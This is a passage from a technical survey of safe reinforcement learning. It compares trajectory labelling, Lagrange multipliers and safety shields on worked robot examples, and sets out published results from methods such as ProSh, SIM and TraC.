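Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in an accident. The shield has information only about the room the robot is in, not about what the policy would have done in the other, so to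 enforce the limit it has to restrict the fatal action in at least one room. This interferes with a policy that takes the fatal action only in that room and therefore meets the limit. Labels on whole runs have a similar problem, because an average also depends on runs other than the one being labelled.

Tracking risk alone doesn't solve this, because the fatal action uses exactly the 50 points available in each room, so the shield allows it in both. A shield that assumes the worst about the other room is safe, but in the experiments by Heck and colleagues it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows. Their alternative starts with a strict shield and, after each episode, permits more of the agent's attempted actions if the total risk stays within the limit. This shield is safe and much less restrictive, but it can require storing a very large record of past decisions.

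### Learning the model

A shield can also estimate its model from experience. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimates and recalculates what to block every 1,000 episodes. Such a shield doesn't need a model in advance, but it may miss dangers that the agent hasn't yet encountered.

Goodall and Belardinelli developed shielding with approximate models in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and extended it in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). The later method uses a learned model of how the environment responds to actions.

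A shield with such a model can simulate what might follow an action and block the action if too many simulations end badly. This does not guarantee safety. Even if the model is perfect, 100 simulations without an accident show only that the risk is below 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. And if the model is wrong about the ice, more simulations will repeat the error.

A fixed dataset makes shielding even harder, because the agent can't gather more data where the model is uncertain. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from such a dataset, which is also the setting for TraC. The shield clearly improved the average of the worst 1 per cent of results. With small datasets, however, the policies were so cautious that their reward was barely above zero.

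### Shielding a cost budget

To enforce a limit on total cost, a shield can track the remaining budget, as Brahmanage and Kumar's method does, and block any action that might make it impossible to stay within that budget. With a correct model, this keeps every run within the limit. But a CMDP limits only the average cost across runs, so the shield is stricter than necessary and may earn less reward.

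*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the idea to a limit on average cost. Its shield uses a critic that estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's preferred action would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes it with the safest one. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 left, its preferred action leads to a cost of at least 14, and the safest action leads to at least 4. The shield allows the preferred action 60 per cent of the time and uses the safest one otherwise, because 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. The robot continues with a budget of 14 in the first case and 4 in the second. Some runs can therefore exceed the limit while the average stays within it.

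ProSh also adjusts the budget after chance events. If an action had a lowest expected cost of 8 but leads to a state where the lowest expected cost is 12, the budget rises by 4. If the outcome is better than expected, the budget falls. The limit therefore still applies on average.

This fixed way of sharing the budget can reduce reward. In the two-room example, the robot enters either room with half the budget needed for a guaranteed accident, so it may take the fatal action half the time in each. It can't always take that action in one room and never in the other, even though the total risk would be the same and one room might offer a far higher reward. So the proof that ProSh can reach the best feasible return covers only deterministic environments.

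The safety guarantee depends on the critic. The expected cost can exceed the starting budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ at 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 20, which is twice the limit in most of the paper's experiments. ProSh doesn't need a model of the environment, but it brings back the estimates of future cost that SIM and TraC were designed to avoid.

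### Tests against Lagrangian methods and CPO

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with two Lagrangian methods and CPO, among others, on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Both Lagrangian methods used TD3, one with the ordinary multiplier update and the other with the PID rule. The table shows average cost during training over three runs.

| Task and cost limit | ProSh | Lagrangian methods | CPO | ProSh's reward compared with CPO's |
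|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed limit (10) | Always within | Ordinary over, PID similar to ProSh | Over later in training | Higher |
| Hopper, speed limit (10) | Always within | Both over | Over | Similar |
| Point robot, circling (10) | Within after a few steps | Both over | Over | Similar |
| Car, circling (10) | Within after a few steps | Both over | Over | Very slightly lower |
| Point robot, goals (5) | Mostly within, with some breaches | Both far over | Slightly over | Lower |
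| Car, goals (5) | Within on average, but not in every run | Both far over | Over | Slightly lower |

ProSh was clearly safer during training and usually lost little reward. PPO-Saute, a version of the method from *Saute RL*, was also safe on every task where the paper reports its cost. It had the highest reward on the hopper but almost none on the two goal tasks.

The baselines might have done better with tuning, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used the default settings of the OmniSafe library. Lagrangian methods are sensitive to such settings, as the PID experiments showed. In contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tries several cost limits and step sizes for its Lagrangian baseline and, among the settings that solve the task, keeps those with the fewest violations.

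*ShieldVLA* (2026) compares a shielding method with SafeVLA, the Lagrangian method for robots from the SafeDojo comparison. It reports that the shielding method had the lowest collision rates and the highest success rates in nearly all the environments tested. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation.

A shield can also be used with a Lagrange multiplier. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adds a shield and an extra safety term to PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier can then push the policy toward lower cost while the shield blocks some of the remaining unsafe actions.

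These methods require different kinds of computation. Jansen and colleagues spent up to 5.5 hours calculating a shield in advance, but the agent could then look up the risks in a table. ProSh avoids this step but must train a second policy and critic for safety. An ordinary Lagrangian method needs neither a game nor a backup policy, but it offers no protection while the multiplier is still adjusting.

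None of the comparisons in *ProSh*, *Probabilistic Option Shielding* and *ShieldVLA* includes a method trained on good and bad trajectories. Published scores can't be compared directly, partly because SIM's main tests used a limit of 18 on the goal tasks and ProSh's used 5. A useful comparison would give SIM and a shielded agent the same limit and the same number of training steps, including those needed for SIM's starting policy, and would count violations both during and after training.

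### Why an agent may come to need its shield

An agent that earns high rewards with a shield can still be unsafe without it. Suppose the robot in A1 tries to go right, up the ramp, but the shield sends it down to B1 instead, where it earns a reward of 1. If the robot credits the reward to going right, it learns that going right is a good action. This does no harm while the shield is on, but the robot drives up the ramp once somebody removes the shield.

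Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing the agent whenever the shield overrides its action. The agent can then learn that going right is bad without ever doing it, but it is not guaranteed to unlearn every unsafe action. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training, with or without penalties. In one of their grid worlds, only a shielded agent trained without penalties found the best path.

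The agent still depends on the filter when the filter acts before the agent chooses. The agent never tries the unsafe actions, so it has no experience showing that they are worse than the safe ones.

### Racing without a filter

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a filter to train a policy that then drives without the filter. A simulated car learns to race by imitating an expert controller that sometimes breaks the safety limits. During training, the learner drives and the expert provides the action to imitate in each state the learner reaches, which reduces the drift that affects ordinary behaviour cloning.

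For each small batch of data, training consists of one ordinary imitation step and then up to eight safety steps. In a safety step, the filter finds the safe action closest to the network's output, and training moves the output towards it. The filter counts an action as safe if it predicts that the car would stay within the track for the next 15 time steps if it took that action and then braked while steering to the centre.

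The table shows the results with the filter off. An episode counts as a violation if the car leaves the allowed part of the track or turns more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Training method | Violating episodes | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert's filtered actions | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
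| Imitation plus an adjustable multiplier, better of two versions | 12.8% | 5.178 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Alternating the two kinds of step cut violations from 15 to 1 per cent without slowing the car. The 1 per cent represents seven violations in 720 episodes, all from two of the six training runs. The second row also shows a policy that copied safe actions but was still unsafe.

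The safety steps also needed enough weight. Across the three lowest weights tested, 12.7 per cent of episodes had a violation, compared with 1.2 per cent across the two highest. Cao and Borrelli argue that the weight only has to be large enough, whereas the penalty method's weight needs careful tuning. Violations also rose, to 6.1 per cent, when the target safe actions stayed fixed during each block of safety steps instead of being recalculated before every step.

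Much of the benefit seems to come from the data that the safer policy collected. Cao and Borrelli trained a new network by plain imitation on the final data from a run with safety steps. This network had violations in 3.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 30.6 per cent for a network trained on data from a plain imitation run. The safety steps had led the car into states where the expert's actions were safer to copy.

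The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to the racing task because the proof assumes that each safety step mainly changes the actions that need correcting. In the race, the filter corrected actions in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used for safety training, and 88 to 95 per cent of the change in actions occurred in states that needed no correction.

A run-time filter was still the safest option. It eliminated the expert's violations, which otherwise occurred in 26 per cent of episodes, and slowed its laps by only about 0.05 seconds. Cao and Borrelli still recommend such a filter as a fallback because their guarantee, even where it applies, covers only the states in the training data.

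## One small problem solved by labels, by a multiplier and by a shield

A delivery robot starts every run by choosing one of two routes. The safe route has a return of 10 and no cost, and the risky route has a return of 20 and a cost of 30. The limit on average cost is 18. These averages match those of the earlier robot that could go fast or slowly, but here the risky route has a cost of exactly 30 every time, so any difference between the methods comes from how they apply the limit.

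If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, its expected return is 10 + 10p and its expected cost is 30p. To keep the expected cost within the limit of 18, p can be at most 18/30, so the best feasible policy takes the risky route 60 per cent of the time. Its expected cost is 18 and its expected return is 16. Most individual runs cost more than 18, and the rest cost less.

The extra return of 6 comes entirely from randomising. A robot that always makes the same choice has to take the safe route, because the risky one's average cost of 30 is over the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) warns that random choices can be hard to defend in areas such as autonomous driving, where people want explanations and someone to hold accountable. But ruling them out makes planning harder. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning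 in Polynomial Time* (2024), the best randomised policy under an average limit can be computed efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### The multiplier finds the price but not the policy

At a price of λ per unit of cost, the risky route is worth 20 − 30λ and the safe route is worth 10. They tie at λ = 1/3. The highest value of the Lagrangian at each price is

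d(λ) = max(20 − 12λ, 10 + 18λ)

This is lowest at λ = 1/3, where it equals 16, the best feasible return, as the zero-gap theorem implies. But with that multiplier, every p gets the same score, including p = 1, which violates the limit by 12.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this situation with rock-paper-scissors. If one player picks each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well against them, but only the even mix still does well once that player adapts. In the robot's case, λ adapts. It rises if the robot always takes the risky route, falls if it always takes the safe one, and stays constant only when p = 0.6.

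A learner that always picks the route with the higher reward after the λ penalty never settles on p = 0.6. The table shows such a learner updating λ after every run with a step size of 0.01, so λ rises by 0.12 after a risky run and falls by 0.18 after a safe one.

| Run | λ before the run | Value of the risky route | Choice | λ after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | Risky | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 16.4 | Risky | 0.24 |
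| 3 | 0.24 | 12.8 | Risky | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 9.2 | Safe | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 14.6 | Risky | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 11 | Risky | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 7.4 | Safe | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 12.8 | Risky | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 9.2 | Safe | 0.18 |

After run 9, λ is back at 0.18, so runs 5 to 9 repeat forever. Three of those five runs are risky, which gives an average cost of 18 and an average return of 16. The runs solve the problem on average, but no single policy does. The robot always takes the risky route if training stops after run 5, and always takes the safe route if it stops after run 6.

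A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1/3, but the learner still switches between the two routes. Paternain and colleagues describe the update as moving downhill on d(λ), which here is V-shaped, with no flat part at the bottom.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the same effect with an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third. With the best multipliers, all policies score equally. In the experiment, the probability of staying in a region jumped between 0 and 1, and no single policy met the requirement, although the average over time did. With a more common method that improves the policy in small steps, the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier had passed the value at which the policy should have switched. The multiplier kept growing during the delay, which made the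 temporary violations larger.

The paper's remedy is to train one policy that takes λ as an input, then keep updating λ while the agent is in use. The long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one if the policy is optimal for each λ. The average return falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest distance between a run's cost and the limit. For the robot, B is 18, so the bound is 1.62, although the cycle in the table achieves the optimal return. Averaging all the policies from training would also give p = 0.6. This is easy with two routes but impractical with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour.

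### Labels and a strict shield leave the budget unused

Under the labelling rule of Hoang and colleagues, every risky run is bad because its cost of 30 exceeds the limit of 18. Safe runs are good if R_G, the return that a good run must reach, is at most 10. A robot trained to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones always takes the safe route. Its return is 10 and its average cost is zero, so it uses none of the limit. The sorting rule of Gong and colleagues also puts every risky run in the undesirable set, so TraC pushes the policy towards the safe route too.

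A shield that keeps every run within 18 gives the same result. Before the robot sets off, its remaining budget is 18 and the risky route needs 30, so the shield blocks that route.

However, a shield can block actions without wasting the budget. ProSh, the shield for average cost described earlier, would let the robot take the risky route 60 per cent of the time, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. A shield loses return here when it applies the limit to every run instead of to the average.

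Labels can't prevent this loss, because a risky run gets the same label whether its policy takes that route 60 per cent of the time or always. Only the policy that always takes it breaks the limit on average cost, and it is impossible to tell from a single run which policy produced it.

Hoang and colleagues' approach keeps the limit of 18 on a run's total cost but applies it to every run instead of the average. This changes the condition from E[C(τ)] ≤ 18 to C(τ) ≤ 18, which is stricter, although they say that the approach "does not modify the trajectory based cost constraint". The stricter condition holds only when the labels reflect what the agent did, since imitating lucky runs can break even the average limit.

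### When a limit on every run is worth having

The stricter limit makes sense when a low cost in one run can't make up for a high cost in another. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car's fuel tank. A car that uses less than a full tank on average will still run out of fuel if one trip needs more. The paper also mentions medical treatment and disaster relief.

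An average limit can also spread risk unevenly. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum, a task in which better performance is less safe. Under an average limit, agents trained with a Lagrangian method or CPO learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average met the limit, but some runs were much less safe than others. In a hospital, a policy like this could exceed a safe dose for some patients and still meet the average limit by undertreating others.

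A limit on the average is better when runs share one budget. Suppose a company makes 100 deliveries a month and has 1,800 units to spend on wear and repairs. Sending 60 robots by the risky route and 40 by the safe one uses the whole budget and gives a total return of 1,600. A limit of 18 on every run reduces the total return to 1,000 and leaves the whole budget unspent. A dispatcher can also fix the schedule in advance, so routes don't have to be chosen at random.

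How much return the stricter limit gives up depends on how much cost comes at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a small problem in which an agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. With a limit of 5 on every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, for a return of 5. With a limit of 5 on the average, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average return is also 5, but a third of its runs exceed 5 units of damage and a sixth earn nothing. The limit on every run doesn't reduce the return here because damage comes one unit at a time, rather than 30 at once as on the risky route.

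Many tasks fall in between. Suppose a robot can take any of three shortcuts during a run:

| Shortcut | Extra return | Cost | Return per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 0.67 |

With a limit of 18 on the average, the robot always takes A and takes B eight times out of nine, for an extra return of 16.1. If the same limit applies to every run, the robot can't take both A and B, because their total cost is 19. Its best choice is then B and C, which gives an extra return of 14 but leaves out A, the shortcut with the best ratio. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit a fixed capacity. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding the best policy under a limit at every moment is NP-hard. They also prove that randomising never helps under such a limit, so these policies at least avoid the problem of accountability.

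The agent needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. In Castellano and colleagues' problem, a policy that can't count its left moves has to go right immediately to be sure of staying within the limit. In Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum experiment, an agent that couldn't see its remaining budget similarly left much of it unused and performed much worse. The policies in SIM and TraC take only the current state as input, so they have the same problem unless someone adds the accumulated cost to that state.

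### Whether a looser label limit closes the gap

Since labelling at 18 is too strict for an average limit of 18, a developer could try labelling at a higher number. In the two-route problem, this changes nothing until the label limit reaches 30. At that point the risky runs also count as safe, and the return thresholds determine what happens:

- If R_G is 15, only risky runs are good. The clone always takes the risky route and has a cost of 30.
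- If R_G is 10, both kinds of run are good. The clone keeps the starting policy's mix, so a policy that took the risky route 80 per cent of the time stays at an average cost of 24.

No label limit produces the 60 per cent mix except by coincidence. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best return under a limit on every run can jump when the limit changes slightly. Here the best return jumps from 10 to 20 when the limit reaches 30, so it is never the 16 that the average limit allows.

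A looser label limit works better when run costs vary smoothly. Suppose a policy's run costs are spread evenly between 0 and 36. The policy meets the average limit of 18, but a label limit of 18 marks half its runs as bad, and the remaining runs average only 9. Raising the label limit to 36 keeps every run. But the right label limit depends on the distribution of costs, which changes as the policy learns. The developer would have to keep measuring the average cost and adjusting the label limit to match. The multiplier update already makes this kind of correction.

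The developer could also train a clone on a chosen mixture of 60 risky runs and 40 safe ones. The clone would reproduce the mixture, because the routes involve no luck. But the proportions depend on the average cost of the whole set, so labels on single runs can't determine them.

Tightening a limit on average damage to protect every run also fails. In Castellano and colleagues' problem, any limit above zero produces a policy that sometimes exceeds 5 units of damage, because a long series of left moves remains possible. Only a limit of zero rules this out, but it also reduces the return from 5 to 0.

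### The three approaches compared

In the table, A marks entries based on argument, including mathematical proof, and E marks entries based on experiment. Almost all the experiments took place in simulators.

| | Labels | Multiplier | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The return of each run and whether it broke the limit (A) | The size of each run's cost (A) | What each action can lead to (A) |
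| Violations during training | Yes for SIM (A); no new runs for TraC (A) | Yes, often repeatedly (E) | None with a correct model (A); some with learned estimates (E) |
| Guarantee | Average cost within the limit if a policy can avoid every bad run (A) | Long-run average within the limit while λ keeps adjusting (A) | Every run within the rule if the model is correct (A) |
| When safe runs are rare | Little to imitate (A); mixed results (E) | Smaller violations still count as progress (A) | Works if a safe action exists (A); can fail if it looks too few steps ahead (E) |
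| When the limit changes | New labels and new training (A) | More training, or only a new target for λ (A) | A new filter or starting budget (A) |
| Needs at run time | The policy (A) | Usually the policy; a running λ if choices tie (A, E) | The policy and the filter (A, E) |

Labels need the least information about cost, only yes-or-no answers, whereas a multiplier needs numbers. A shield needs a model, but not necessarily one with probabilities. Castellano and colleagues show that an agent can learn the smallest safe budget for each action once it has seen every possible outcome at least once. For a problem with eight states and four actions, their formula requires about 90 trials of each action in each state for 95 per cent confidence if the rarest outcome happens one time in ten, and about 9,200 if it happens one time in a thousand. Some of those trials end in accidents, so they should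 be run in a simulator.

SIM violates the limit during training almost by design, because it fills its bad set with unsafe runs from its own policy. TraC makes no new runs, but collecting its dataset already incurred costs. Castellano and colleagues note that multiplier methods typically guarantee safety only in the long run, with no bound on the number of violations before then. Stooke and colleagues measured swings in cost that show this is also a problem in practice. A shield acts from the first step, although ProSh's learned critic still let some breaches through.

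The guarantee for labels applies only to an idealised form of cloning, not to SIM or TraC. The multiplier's guarantee covers a long sequence of runs, but not the final policy. Only the shield has a guarantee that covers single runs, provided its model is correct.

When almost every run breaks the limit, the good set is nearly empty, a weakness SIM's developers acknowledge. With a limit of zero, SIM's best runs still had low costs on most tasks, but UNIQ did badly when few of its unlabelled runs were safe. A multiplier can still learn from the size of each breach. A shield doesn't need safe runs to copy, but it has to look far enough ahead to keep a safe action available, which it failed to do in the harder Pac-Man games.

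Changing the limit from 18 to 12 turns some good runs into bad ones. If the costs were recorded, a computer can relabel the runs, but a person who gave only yes-or-no answers has to review them again. Either way, the policy needs retraining. With an ordinary multiplier, training has to continue until λ reaches its new level. If the policy already takes λ as an input, the limit appears only in the update for λ, so changing the limit should need no retraining. Showing the agent its remaining budget has a similar benefit. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. They performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs over the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 made the policies safer.

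After training, a policy trained on labels runs by itself. So does a policy trained with a multiplier, unless the task has ties like the one between the two routes. In that case, the agent has to keep updating λ or store a mixture of policies. A shield has to stay on, because an agent trained with one can still be unsafe without it, as in the racing experiment.
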